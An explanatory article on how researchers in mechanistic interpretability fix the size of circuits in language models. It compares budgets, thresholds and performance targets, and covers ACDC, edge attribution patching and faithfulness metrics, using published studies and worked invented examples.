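# Circuit size and minimality in mechanistic interpretability

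## What a circuit is and how its size gets fixed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. Much of the field works with circuits, each a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The term goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), which argued that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms. That paper studied networks that recognise images, but most later work on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

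One reason researchers generally want small circuits is the belief that language models carry out their capabilities through small subnetworks. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) call this the "circuit hypothesis" in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. If it is right, researchers can understand one capability by studying a few dozen parts and ignoring thousands of others. The evidence so far is mixed. Shi and colleagues put six published circuits through three strict statistical tests. The two circuits that programmers had hard-coded into a model passed all three. Of the four that researchers had found in trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none, although all four differed greatly from random subnetworks.

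The other reason is practical, and it holds whether or not the hypothesis is true. Proving that no smaller circuit would work requires testing every subset of the current one. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets (Senthil Kumar, 2026, *Circuit Condensation*), which a computer can test in full, but a circuit with 400 connections has 2^400, too many for any computer to test.

These two reasons are easy to confuse. A researcher who decides in advance to keep 1% of a model's connections cannot then cite that figure as evidence that the behaviour occupies 1% of the model. The evidence has to come from how well those connections perform. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this by treating "circuit" as an operational term whose meaning depends on how the researcher draws the model's graph, selects connections and measures success.

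### The model as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. For each position in the text, the model maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Components read from the stream and add their output back into it. Attention heads move information from one position to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process information at a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is a standard subject of circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block.

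Components only add to the stream, so the input to any component is the sum of the initial encoding of the text and the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers usually credit this picture to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A head in the second layer contributes its own term to the input of a head in the ninth, so one can treat the two as directly connected despite the six layers between them. The model becomes a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, with edges from each node to the nodes downstream of it. Each edge stands for one term in the downstream node's input.

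The number of edges in a model depends on how they are counted. An attention head reads the stream through three inputs, called the query, key and value. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives each of these its own incoming edges and reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. If all the heads in a layer share a single input, as in Senthil Kumar's count, the same model has 2,041. A node can also be smaller than a head, such as a single neuron or a learned feature. Learned features are patterns of activity that researchers extract with a second network because they are easier to interpret. "Component" here means any unit that a circuit may include.

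### Ablation and patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification. It measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Something inside GPT-2 small must detect that John appears twice and steer the output towards the other name.

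To find out which components do this work, researchers ablate them, which means replacing a component's activation (its output on a given input) with a value that no longer carries its normal signal. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's activation on another input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zeros, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a kind of constant. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The choice of replacement can change which circuit a search returns.

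Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input, and it takes three runs of the model. The first run uses the original sentence. The second uses a corrupted version, and the researcher stores the activations. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to "Sally", so that no name repeats and the model gives Mary and John about equal probability. The third run uses the original sentence again, but with one component or edge set to its stored value from the Sally sentence. If patching an edge lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.4, the edge's information about who gave the drink to whom contributed 1.1 to that difference. The corrupted sentence stays close to the original so that a component that only tracks grammar behaves much the same on both, and patching it changes little.

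The same trick makes it possible to run a circuit alone. Every edge inside the circuit carries its normal signal and every edge outside it carries the corrupted one. Write i = 1 for an edge in the circuit and i = 0 for an edge outside it, z for the sending component's output on the current run and z′ for its output on the corrupted sentence. The input to each component is then

sum over incoming edges of [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ].

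When every i is 1, this is the full model run on the original sentence, and when every i is 0, it is the model run on the Sally sentence.

### Measuring whether the circuit works

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. A common formula comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, adopted it too:

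faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the chosen measure of performance, such as the average logit difference. N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. If m(N) = 3.5, m(∅) = 0.5 and m(C) = 2.9, then faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model.

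Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name, and a circuit that omits them may outperform the full model on the task. If the aim is to reproduce the model's behavior, a faithfulness of 1.2 is as far off as 0.8.

Some researchers don't subtract the empty circuit's score. Wang and colleagues took the difference between the model's score and the circuit's, which was 0.46 for their circuit of 26 attention heads, and reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance (3.10 out of 3.56). On the invented numbers above, their method would give 2.9 / 3.5, or 83%, whereas subtracting the empty circuit's score first gives 80%. This gap widens as the empty circuit's score rises, so percentages from different papers are often not comparable.

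Other studies replace the logit difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from the full model's. A lower score is better, and zero means the probabilities are identical. The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 50% and "John" 1%, while a circuit gives them 5% and 0.1%. The ratio between the names is 50 to 1 in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and the circuit gets a perfect score on that measure. It still scores poorly on KL divergence, because it has moved most of the probability to words that the model did not favour.

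Faithfulness alone is a weak requirement because the whole model trivially satisfies it, so researchers also look for completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete to the degree that it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backup components that take over only when the usual ones fail. Marks and colleagues check completeness by ablating the circuit and testing whether the rest of the model can still do the task. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary, but researchers have defined "unnecessary" in several conflicting ways.

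### Scoring and stopping

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow in three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric. They then decide how finely to divide the model into a graph. Finally, they patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. Most automated methods, including the reinforcement-learning agents of *MechRL* (2026), take over this third step, which is the most laborious.

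In that third step, the researcher has to score the edges by importance and decide how many to keep.

Scoring has a fairly clear target, the change in the metric when one patches a single edge. Doing this exactly for GPT-2 small would take 32,491 patched runs for every example, so researchers approximate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching the edge from component u to component v as

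(z′ − z) · (slope of the loss with respect to v's input),

where z and z′ are u's outputs on the original and corrupted sentences, and the loss is the metric with its sign reversed. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge at once. The weakness is that the slope comes from one point. If the loss happens to be flat there and steep a little further on, an important edge gets a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues proposed a variant, EAP-IG (the IG stands for integrated gradients), that averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and the original input. They found that the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's across their six tasks.

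However good the scores are, they give only a ranking. Nothing in a ranking says where to cut. There are three common ways to decide:

- A budget fixes the number or fraction of components in advance. One older method keeps the k attention heads with the highest importance scores, for whatever k the researcher picks.
- A threshold fixes the smallest effect that counts as important, and keeps everything above it.
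- A performance target fixes how well the circuit must do and leaves its size free. Senthil Kumar takes the smallest circuit whose accuracy is within 0.05 of the full graph's.

A small invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model has eight edges, and patching them one at a time lowers the logit difference by 1.10, 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. Suppose also that these effects are additive. They sum to 3.0, the gap between the full model and the empty circuit in the earlier calculation. For comparison, suppose a second behaviour has the same total effect, spread evenly at 0.375 per edge.

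| Stopping rule | Uneven scores: edges kept | Faithfulness | Even scores: edges kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 3 edges | 3 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Threshold of 0.05 | 6 | 0.98 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness of at least 0.85 | 4 | 0.90 | 7 | 0.88 |

On the uneven list, one ranking yields circuits of three, four and six edges, and none of them is a mistake. On the even list, the budget again fixes the circuit at three edges, and only the drop in faithfulness to 0.38 shows that the behaviour is spread across the whole model. Reporting the size without the faithfulness would describe two very different behaviours in the same way.

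Choosing a threshold carries a similar risk. Marks and colleagues wanted to label every node of one circuit by hand, so they set a fairly high threshold of 0.1 to keep the work manageable. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. That may be a sensible trade for hand labeling, but it leaves nearly four-fifths of the measured performance unexplained.

In real models, the effects of removing edges don't add up neatly. Two edges that back each other up can each seem unnecessary when tested alone, even though the model needs at least one of them. This is one reason some methods combine scoring edges with deciding when to stop removing them. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output, tries removing each edge in turn, and deletes it permanently if the KL divergence rises by less than a threshold. Each later test runs on a graph without the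 edges already deleted, so changing the threshold can change the measured importance of the edges that remain.

Even so, one can partly separate the two. For its comparisons, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) recorded the order in which ACDC deleted edges and used it to extract a circuit of a size fixed beforehand. This turns a threshold method into a budget method. The order is a rough ranking at best, since ACDC starts at the output and may delete an edge early partly because of its position.

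Researchers also combine the rules. Hanna and colleagues built circuits under a series of budgets, from 30 edges up to 1,000, and tried 2,000 if none of those circuits was faithful. They set themselves the goal of finding a circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges.

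## Keeping a fixed number of components

The simplest way to apply a budget is top-k selection, which keeps the k highest-scoring components and ablates the rest.

In top-k selection, the researcher sets the circuit's size by choosing k, while the model determines which components are selected and how well they perform together. With k = 40, the method returns 40 components whether the behaviour depends on two or on hundreds.

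Published values of k often have little justification. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, kept 12 components in an early version of their study, and they now write that tractability was the only reason for that number. They later added a budget of 40 to match the scale of earlier work on learned features. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, keep 4,000 edges in GPT-2 Large, 10,000 in GPT-2 XL and 5,000 in GPT-J, although GPT-J is about four times the size of GPT-2 XL.

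*IBCircuit* (2026) also uses a budget, though it calls its method an adaptive threshold. It learns an importance weight for each component, then applies the lowest cut-off that leaves at most k components above it, where k is chosen by the researcher.

### Adding components until 90% of the effect is reached

Kumar and colleagues select components in two stages. They first keep the top k components as candidates. They then add candidates to the circuit one at a time, strongest first, until the circuit has 90% of the effect of the whole candidate set. The circuit can therefore have fewer than k components, and a performance target appears to set its size.

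But the 90% is a share of a total that depends on k. Suppose that three components have effects of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, that 37 others have effects of 0.01 each, and that effects add.

| Budget k | Effect of all k candidates | 90% of that | Components returned | Effect of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.540 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.621 | 6 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.873 | 31 | 0.88 |

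A paper could truthfully report any of these circuits as "the smallest that recovers 90% of the effect". But measured against the effect of all 40 components, the two-component circuit recovers 57%, the six-component circuit 65%, and the 31-component circuit 91%. Once the candidates include all the strong components, every ten extra candidates raise the goal by 0.09, and the circuit needs nine more weak components to meet it.

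If the 37 weak components had no effect, the recipe would return two components at every value of k. Running the search at several values of k is therefore useful, because the circuit stops growing as k increases if a few components account for the effect, and keeps growing if many weak ones contribute. Setting the target at 90% of the full model's effect would remove the dependence on k, provided that k is large enough for the candidates to reach that target.

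The recipe has a second problem when some candidates have negative effects. If three candidates have effects of 0.30, 0.20 and −0.45, the whole set has an effect of only 0.05, and the first component alone exceeds 90% of that. The search therefore stops at one component, which looks like extreme localisation but happens only because the other two candidates together cancel most of the first one's effect.

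### Code models with budgets of 12 and 40

Code models tend to write Python when a prompt doesn't name a language. Kumar and colleagues asked whether a small group of components carries this preference. They studied five open models (CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Coder at 7 and 14 billion) and paired each with three alternatives to Python (Rust, C# and PHP), for a total of 15 settings.

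Their main test set has 64 pairs of prompts built from four templates, such as a function that adds two numbers. One prompt in each pair is in Python and the other is in the target language. Each shows a short function and ends with a comment naming its language, so the next token has to begin a function in that language. They measure preference as the total probability of tokens that open target-language syntax (such as "fn" in Rust) minus the total for Python tokens (such as "def"). This measure ranges from −1 to 1, and the two prompts in a pair differ by about 1.6 on average.

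The components are attention heads and MLP blocks. To choose the candidates, the researchers replace each component's activation with its average while the model reads the target-language prompt, and they keep the k components whose replacement weakens the preference most. To build the circuit, they copy activations from the target-language prompt into the Python prompt and rank the candidates by how far each one moves the model away from Python. Because these tests measure different things, a small k can exclude a component that is good at pushing a Python prompt towards PHP but isn't essential on a PHP prompt.

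Each circuit then has to beat 30 random controls of the same size, because almost any set of components might move the preference a little. Kumar and colleagues compare them using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than their spread would explain. They run 15 tests at the usual 5% level, so roughly one in 20 of the tests with no real effect would pass. To account for this, they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. They call a circuit "specific" if it passes after correction and moves the model towards the target language.

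With k = 12, one setting in 15 has a specific circuit. With k = 40, six do:

| Setting | Size at k = 40 | Shift at k = 40 | Shift as a share of the gap | Shift at k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, Rust | 1 | 0.066 | 4% | 0.066 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, C# | 39 | 0.612 | 41% | −0.019 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, C# | 2 | 0.023 | 1% | 0.005 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, PHP | 2 | 0.049 | 3% | −0.006 |
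| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, PHP | 4 | 1.250 | 71% | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, C# | 1 | 0.018 | 1% | −0.030 |

The first row is the only setting that passes at both budgets.

The headline count of six is generous, because only the PHP circuit in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is both small and strong. It consists of three MLP blocks and one attention head, and copying their activations is enough to make the model prefer PHP on a Python prompt. Four of the other circuits close no more than 4% of the gap between the prompts, so they beat random sets but explain little of the preference. The circuit in the second row has a large effect, but it needs 39 of the 40 candidates, so it is hard to describe as localised.

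That circuit has only four components, well within a budget of 12, but the search with k = 12 found nothing there. Most likely, at least one of the four ranked below twelfth when the researchers chose the candidates. If so, the larger budget helped by adding lower-ranked components to the candidates.

Circuit sizes at k = 40 vary widely. Four settings return all 40 candidates, four return a single component, and the other seven return between two and 39. Two of the four single-component circuits fail the comparison with random controls, so small size alone does not validate a circuit.

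Five results, across the two budgets and a further run on instruction-tuned models, are statistically significant but in the wrong direction. For instance, copying activations from the C# prompt into CodeLlama-7B makes the model more confident in Python, with a shift of −0.43 at k = 40. Kumar and colleagues argue that the search failed, rather than found a circuit that suppresses C#. Late layers compute activations for one specific context, and copying them into another puts the network in a state it would never reach on its own. The model then falls back on its most confident continuation, which is Python after a Python comment.

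The damage does not come from C# itself, since the individual effects of the 40 candidates in CodeLlama-7B sum to similar values for Rust (−0.46), C# (−0.43) and PHP (−0.46). The search returned one harmless MLP block from layer 9 for Rust and PHP, but it found no compact subset for C# and returned all 40 candidates, including the late blocks that cause the damage. The authors report that all five wrong-direction results come from settings where the search returned the full candidate set.

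This is a good reason to publish a circuit's size next to its significance. But a circuit that contains every candidate can still have the intended effect. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the Rust circuit contains all 12 candidates from that run and moves the model by 1.27 in the right direction. The paper doesn't explain why the search stopped after one component for Rust but ran through all 40 for C#, when the summed effects were so similar.

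The budget also affected steering. Kumar and colleagues took the average difference between each circuit component's target-language and Python activations, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it to that component. In the 15 original settings, this never made target-language syntax the most likely next token with circuits from k = 12, but it did in six settings with circuits from k = 40, although stronger steering often made the models' output repetitive.

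Changing the prompts had an even larger effect. On pairs of ordinary functions from a public code collection, the gap between languages fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01, and none of the ten settings tested had a specific circuit. The positions measured in these functions did not come just before a choice of language, so there was hardly any preference to locate.

The study is a preprint that tests two budgets with one random seed. Two budgets are enough to show that k matters, but not whether the number of specific circuits would keep rising at k = 80 or had already peaked at k = 25. Three of the six specific circuits have corrected values of 0.031 against a cut-off of 0.05, so a different draw of random controls might change the count. Because patching effects aren't additive, ranking candidates one by one can also overlook a group of components that only works together. These limitations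 don't make a claim based on one budget any more reliable. The early version of the study tested only k = 12 and concluded that the preference was mostly not localised. Kumar and colleagues now recommend reporting such claims as a curve over budgets.

### Choosing which edges fill the budget

Two researchers with the same scores and the same k can still get different circuits, for example if one ranks edges by signed score and the other by absolute score. Some edges hurt performance on the task, as do the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. Ranking by signed score leaves these edges out, while ranking by absolute score keeps the strongest of them. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute score to keep components with significant negative effects, though they note that signed ranking would give a better-performing circuit.

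Suppose seven edges have effects of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.6 and −0.7, which add up to 1.0, and the circuit can keep four of them. Signed ranking keeps 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, for a faithfulness of 2.1, over twice the model's performance. Absolute ranking keeps 0.9, −0.7, −0.6 and 0.5, for a faithfulness of 0.1, so neither circuit behaves like the model.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, propose a compromise called the positive-negative ratio, which is the minimum share of the budget reserved for the components with the highest positive scores. The rest goes to the remaining components with the highest absolute scores. With a ratio of 0.75, the example circuit first gets the components scoring 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, then the one scoring −0.7, and its faithfulness is 1.1. With a ratio of 0.5, it gets those scoring 0.9, 0.5, −0.7 and −0.6, and its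 faithfulness is back at 0.1. The best ratio varies between models and tasks, so they had to tune it for each combination.

Top-k selection also ignores whether the chosen edges connect. An edge into a component has no effect if the circuit has no edge out of it, and an edge out is useless if there is no edge in, because the component then receives only corrupted input. Researchers usually prune these edges, which leaves the circuit with fewer edges than the budget allowed.

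Hanna and colleagues avoid much of this waste with a greedy search. It starts at the model's output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. In their experiments, this gave more faithful circuits than taking the top edges by absolute score. However, the search can miss a strong edge if it must add a weak one first to reach it.

Nikankin and colleagues replace the greedy search with integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under fixed rules. Write x = 1 for an edge that the circuit keeps and x = 0 for one that it drops. The program then maximises

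sum over all edges of [ score · x ], subject to: sum over all edges of x ≤ k.

Every component in the circuit except the input and output must also have at least one incoming edge and one outgoing edge.

An invented model with two heads, H and G, shows how the three methods differ. Head H has one incoming edge, which scores 0.90, and an edge to each of ten later components, one of which is C. Each of those ten edges scores 0.09, as does the edge from each component to the output. Head G has one edge from the input and one to the output, each scoring 0.30. The budget is three edges.

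| Method | Edges chosen | Total score | Effect of the working circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | input→H, input→G, G→output | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Greedy | G→output, input→G, C→output | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Integer programming | input→H, H→C, C→output | 1.08 | 0.09 |

Top-k selection and the greedy search each include one edge that contributes nothing, and both end up with the path through G. Integer programming uses every edge it selects but finds the worst circuit of the three. The edge into H scored 0.90 when H could reach ten later components, but in this circuit H reaches only one.

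Nikankin and colleagues saw a similar but less extreme problem in their early experiments. Integer programming achieved much higher total scores than the greedy search, without a matching gain in faithfulness. They suspect that the scores inaccurately estimate each edge's importance. The example shows that even exact scores can be misleading once the other edges are removed.

*MINAR* (2026), which studies networks trained to carry out algorithms, guarantees connection in a different way. It goes through the highest-scoring edges in turn and adds the longest path from input to output that passes through each one. Every edge in the circuit is then usable, but K becomes the number of times the method adds a path, not the number of edges in the circuit, and one path can add many edges.

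Nikankin and colleagues also tried to improve the scores before selecting edges. They used bootstrapping, scoring every edge on each of ten random resamples of the training data. Scores were positive on some resamples and negative on others for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, and for 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The method averages each edge's ten scores, computes a 95% confidence interval around the average, and drops any edge whose interval includes zero.

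They tested combinations of these methods on six pairings of a model with a task, using the two summary scores of the MIB benchmark. CMD measures how far circuits of various sizes are from matching the full model, and CPR is higher for circuits that perform well on the task. The best combination beat the greedy search in four of the six pairings on each score, but most of the gains were small. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, for example, CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294.

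On the validation data, bootstrapping alone improved CPR in all six pairings and integer programming alone improved it in two, so cleaner estimates helped that score more than a better search did. But bootstrapping alone made CMD worse in four of the six pairings. For Qwen-2.5 on indirect object identification, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

The competition's organisers later tested the entry on hidden data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the distance from the full model for both the entry and a standard EAP-IG method on nine pairings of task and model. In eight of them, the two distances are within 0.01. In the ninth, multiple-choice questions on Llama-3.1 8B, the entry's distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the standard method and 0.74 for a random circuit. Better edge selection helps in some cases, but each circuit still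 needs to be checked.

### Varying the budget in knowledge editing

Zhao and colleagues use circuits to change facts that a model has learned. A common problem with such edits is that the model can repeat the new fact but can't reason with it. It may correctly name a country's new prime minister but give the wrong answer when asked which party the prime minister leads. Their method finds the circuit for a question of this kind, keeps the K edges with the largest absolute scores, and trains only the parts of the model that belong to that circuit.

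Zhao and colleagues varied the number of edges, K, from 100 to 4,000 in GPT-2 Large. With 100 to 300 edges, the edited model recalled the new fact about 62% of the time but correctly answered only about 25% of the questions that needed four steps of reasoning. Accuracy improved with more edges and levelled off beyond about 2,000. They conclude that recalling a fact depends on a small set of edges and that reasoning with it requires a larger one.

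The experiment supports that conclusion only in part. K controls both how many edges the circuit has and how much of the model training may change, and harder questions might simply require changing more of the model. A comparison on 1,000 cases shows that the choice of edges also matters. Training along the circuit gave 68% accuracy on questions with several steps, against 15% for an equal number of random edges and 39% for training the whole model. But Zhao and colleagues don't report the random comparison at smaller values of K, where it would be most informative about how many edges reasoning needs.

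Still, a plateau is a much better reason for choosing a budget than convention, because it shows that the result no longer depends on the exact number. The plateau holds for one model and for an average over many facts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed K may not suit some edits well, since complex facts may need larger circuits than simple ones.

### Comparing two top-10 lists

Researchers also keep a fixed number of components to check whether two models share a circuit. They list the ten highest-ranked attention heads in each model and compute the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share eight heads, the index is 8/12, or 0.67.

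*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) did this for two transformers with 1,024 attention heads each. Both models predict the next step of simple logical proofs, and one has three-quarters of its weights fixed at zero. Sheng and Fu ranked the heads by how many of the circuit's connections pass through them. The average overlap between the two models' lists was 0.666 on examples that both models solved and 0.554 on near misses, far above what random lists would give. The two models appeared to rely on largely the same heads.

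But many heads had the same count, and the software broke ties by taking them in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead, without changing the circuits or scores, the overlap fell to about 0.028 and 0.027.

For example, suppose each model has three heads that clearly lead the ranking, and the two models have no leading head in common. Hundreds of heads with equal counts are tied for the other seven places on each list. If the software fills those places in numerical order and the same low-numbered heads are tied in both models, it picks the same seven both times. The lists then share seven of 13 distinct heads, for an index of 0.54, although they share none of the leading heads.

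Sheng and Fu also ranked the heads with a different score that produced no ties at the cut-off. The average overlap across nine tasks was 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 expected by chance. The average would be 0.00585 if the two lists shared one head on one task and none on the other eight.

Such a low figure doesn't show that the models work differently, either. A head's number only records its position in the network, and there is no particular reason to expect two separately trained models to have the same function in the same position.

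## Keeping every component above a threshold

With a threshold, the researcher chooses how large an effect must be to count, rather than choosing the circuit's size as with a budget. The size then depends on the model. If a behaviour runs through six edges, the circuit should have about six, and if thousands of edges contribute, it should have thousands. Researchers could then learn something from a circuit's size, provided they had a good reason for the threshold.

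### How ACDC applies its threshold

The best-known threshold method is ACDC, which tests and deletes edges one at a time. Besides the model's graph, it needs a set of original examples, a corrupted partner for each, and a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau). Conmy and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and order its components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component and patch one of the edges leading into it with its corrupted activation. All edges deleted earlier stay patched too.
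3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the patched model's, averaged over the examples.
4. Delete the edge for good if patching it raised the KL divergence by less than τ. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Move on to the next edge, until every edge has had one test.

Write G for the full model and H for what remains of the graph. The condition in step 4 is then

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ.

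Papers state this condition in different ways. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reprints it as above, but Bayat Makou and colleagues leave out the second term, so their formula compares τ with the total KL divergence instead of the increase. Conmy and colleagues themselves swap the two terms in their version for other metrics. Taken literally, that version would delete every edge whose removal worsens performance, so the swap is almost certainly a mistake.

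The choice between the increase and the total matters a great deal. Suppose a model has one strong edge and 100 weak ones. Removing the strong edge raises the KL divergence by 0.2, removing any weak edge raises it by 0.004, and the increases are additive.

| Rule | τ | Visiting order | Edges kept | Final KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 0.005 | Any | The strong edge | 0.400 |
| Total | 0.005 | Any | The strong edge and 99 weak ones | 0.004 |
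| Total | 0.401 | Weak edges first | The strong edge | 0.400 |
| Total | 0.401 | Strong edge first | 50 weak edges | 0.400 |

Under the total rule, τ is a performance target because it limits the total damage to the finished circuit. The earliest deletions use up this limit, even if they include the most important edge in the model. Under the increase rule, τ limits only the damage from each deletion, so the total after n deletions can be as high as nτ. In this example, deleting 100 edges that each fall below the threshold does twice as much damage as deleting the strong edge alone.

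The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues fit the increase rule, regardless of how their formula is written. They extracted circuits from five open Pythia language models with thresholds no higher than 0.0016, and the circuits they used to choose those thresholds have KL divergences between 0.24 and 0.50. The total rule would have stopped the search long before KL divergence reached those values. In the 410-million-parameter model, ACDC deleted about 77,000 edges for a final KL divergence of 0.285, an average of 0.0000037 per deletion. That average is nearly 70 times smaller than τ, so the divergence came from a very large number of deletions that each appeared harmless.

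### Why the same threshold can mean different things

Conmy and colleagues report ACDC circuits at many thresholds for the tasks below. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model has to name the next variable in a Python function's documentation. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

| Task | Metric | τ | Edges kept |
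|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.005 | 258 of 1,377 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.095 | 34 of 1,377 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.067 | 98 of 1,377 |
| Indirect object identification | KL divergence | 0.00398 | 443 of 32,923 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 0.01585 | 68 of about 32,000 |

The first and fourth rows use the same metric and nearly the same threshold, yet ACDC kept 19% of the edges in one model and 1.3% in the other. Neither figure could have been predicted from τ. *MechRL* also uses τ differently, to mean the level of faithfulness that the whole circuit must reach.

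The two docstring circuits found with KL divergence also perform differently on the task. On average, the full model scores the correct name 0.48 logits above the wrong ones. The circuit with 258 edges scores it 0.58 above, but the one with 34 edges scores it 1.7 below. As Conmy and colleagues point out, the smaller circuit closely matches the one that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. But that circuit, which has 37 edges, also fails the task by this measure, scoring the correct name 1.6 logits below the wrong ones. The higher threshold also removed an attention head that the earlier researchers considered helpful but not essential, while the lower one kept it.

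Changing the metric can change which edges count as harmful. With KL divergence, any departure from the model's predictions counts against the circuit. With logit difference, a circuit can score higher than the full model. Conmy and colleagues tried a version of ACDC that aimed to match the full model's logit difference of about 3.55 on indirect object identification, and in one run the circuit's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as edges were removed. Whenever the score was above the model's, deleting a useful edge looked like an improvement because it brought the score closer to the target. Whether ACDC kept an edge could therefore depend on when it tested that edge.

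When ACDC was set to maximize the logit difference instead, it never recovered the heads that lower the correct name's logit. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. The 443-edge run in the table included these heads and others that the original study of the task had not documented.

The dataset affects which edges ACDC keeps because τ applies to an average over examples. If removing an edge raises the KL divergence by 0.03 on one example in ten and has no effect on the rest, the average increase is 0.003, and ACDC deletes the edge at a threshold of 0.005. If the dataset contained only the examples where the edge has an effect, ACDC would keep it.

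The visiting order matters even under the increase rule, because real increases in KL divergence do not add up as they did in the invented model. Near a perfect match, a small shift in the predictions produces very little divergence, and doubling the shift roughly quadruples the divergence. Suppose 20 identical edges each push the predictions equally far in the same direction, so that removing n of them gives a KL divergence of 0.0005 · n². Removing the first edge raises the divergence by 0.0005, the second by 0.0015, the fifth by 0.0045 and the sixth by 0.0055. With τ = 0.005, ACDC deletes the first five edges it visits and keeps the other 15, although all 20 are identical.

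Removing any one of these edges from the intact model would raise the KL divergence by 0.0005, a tenth of the threshold. A method that tested each edge only on the intact model would therefore delete all 20, and the KL divergence would rise to 0.2. ACDC avoids this by repeating the measurement after each deletion, but its circuit then depends on the order in which it tests the edges. Conmy and colleagues always went from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. They note that the order affected their results in one task, in which a two-layer model continues text that appeared earlier in the passage.

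### Eleven thresholds on five Pythia models

Nobody can know the right τ in advance, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tried several on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their task, the model reads five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The corrupted version replaces the repeated five words with other random ones, so the model has nothing to copy.

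They ran ACDC on each model with 11 thresholds from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁶, each about 2.5 times smaller than the last. For every circuit they recorded the share of edges kept and the KL divergence on 225 examples that the search had not used. They then discarded any threshold if another gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the full model. The remaining thresholds form a Pareto frontier, along which a smaller circuit always matches the full model less well.

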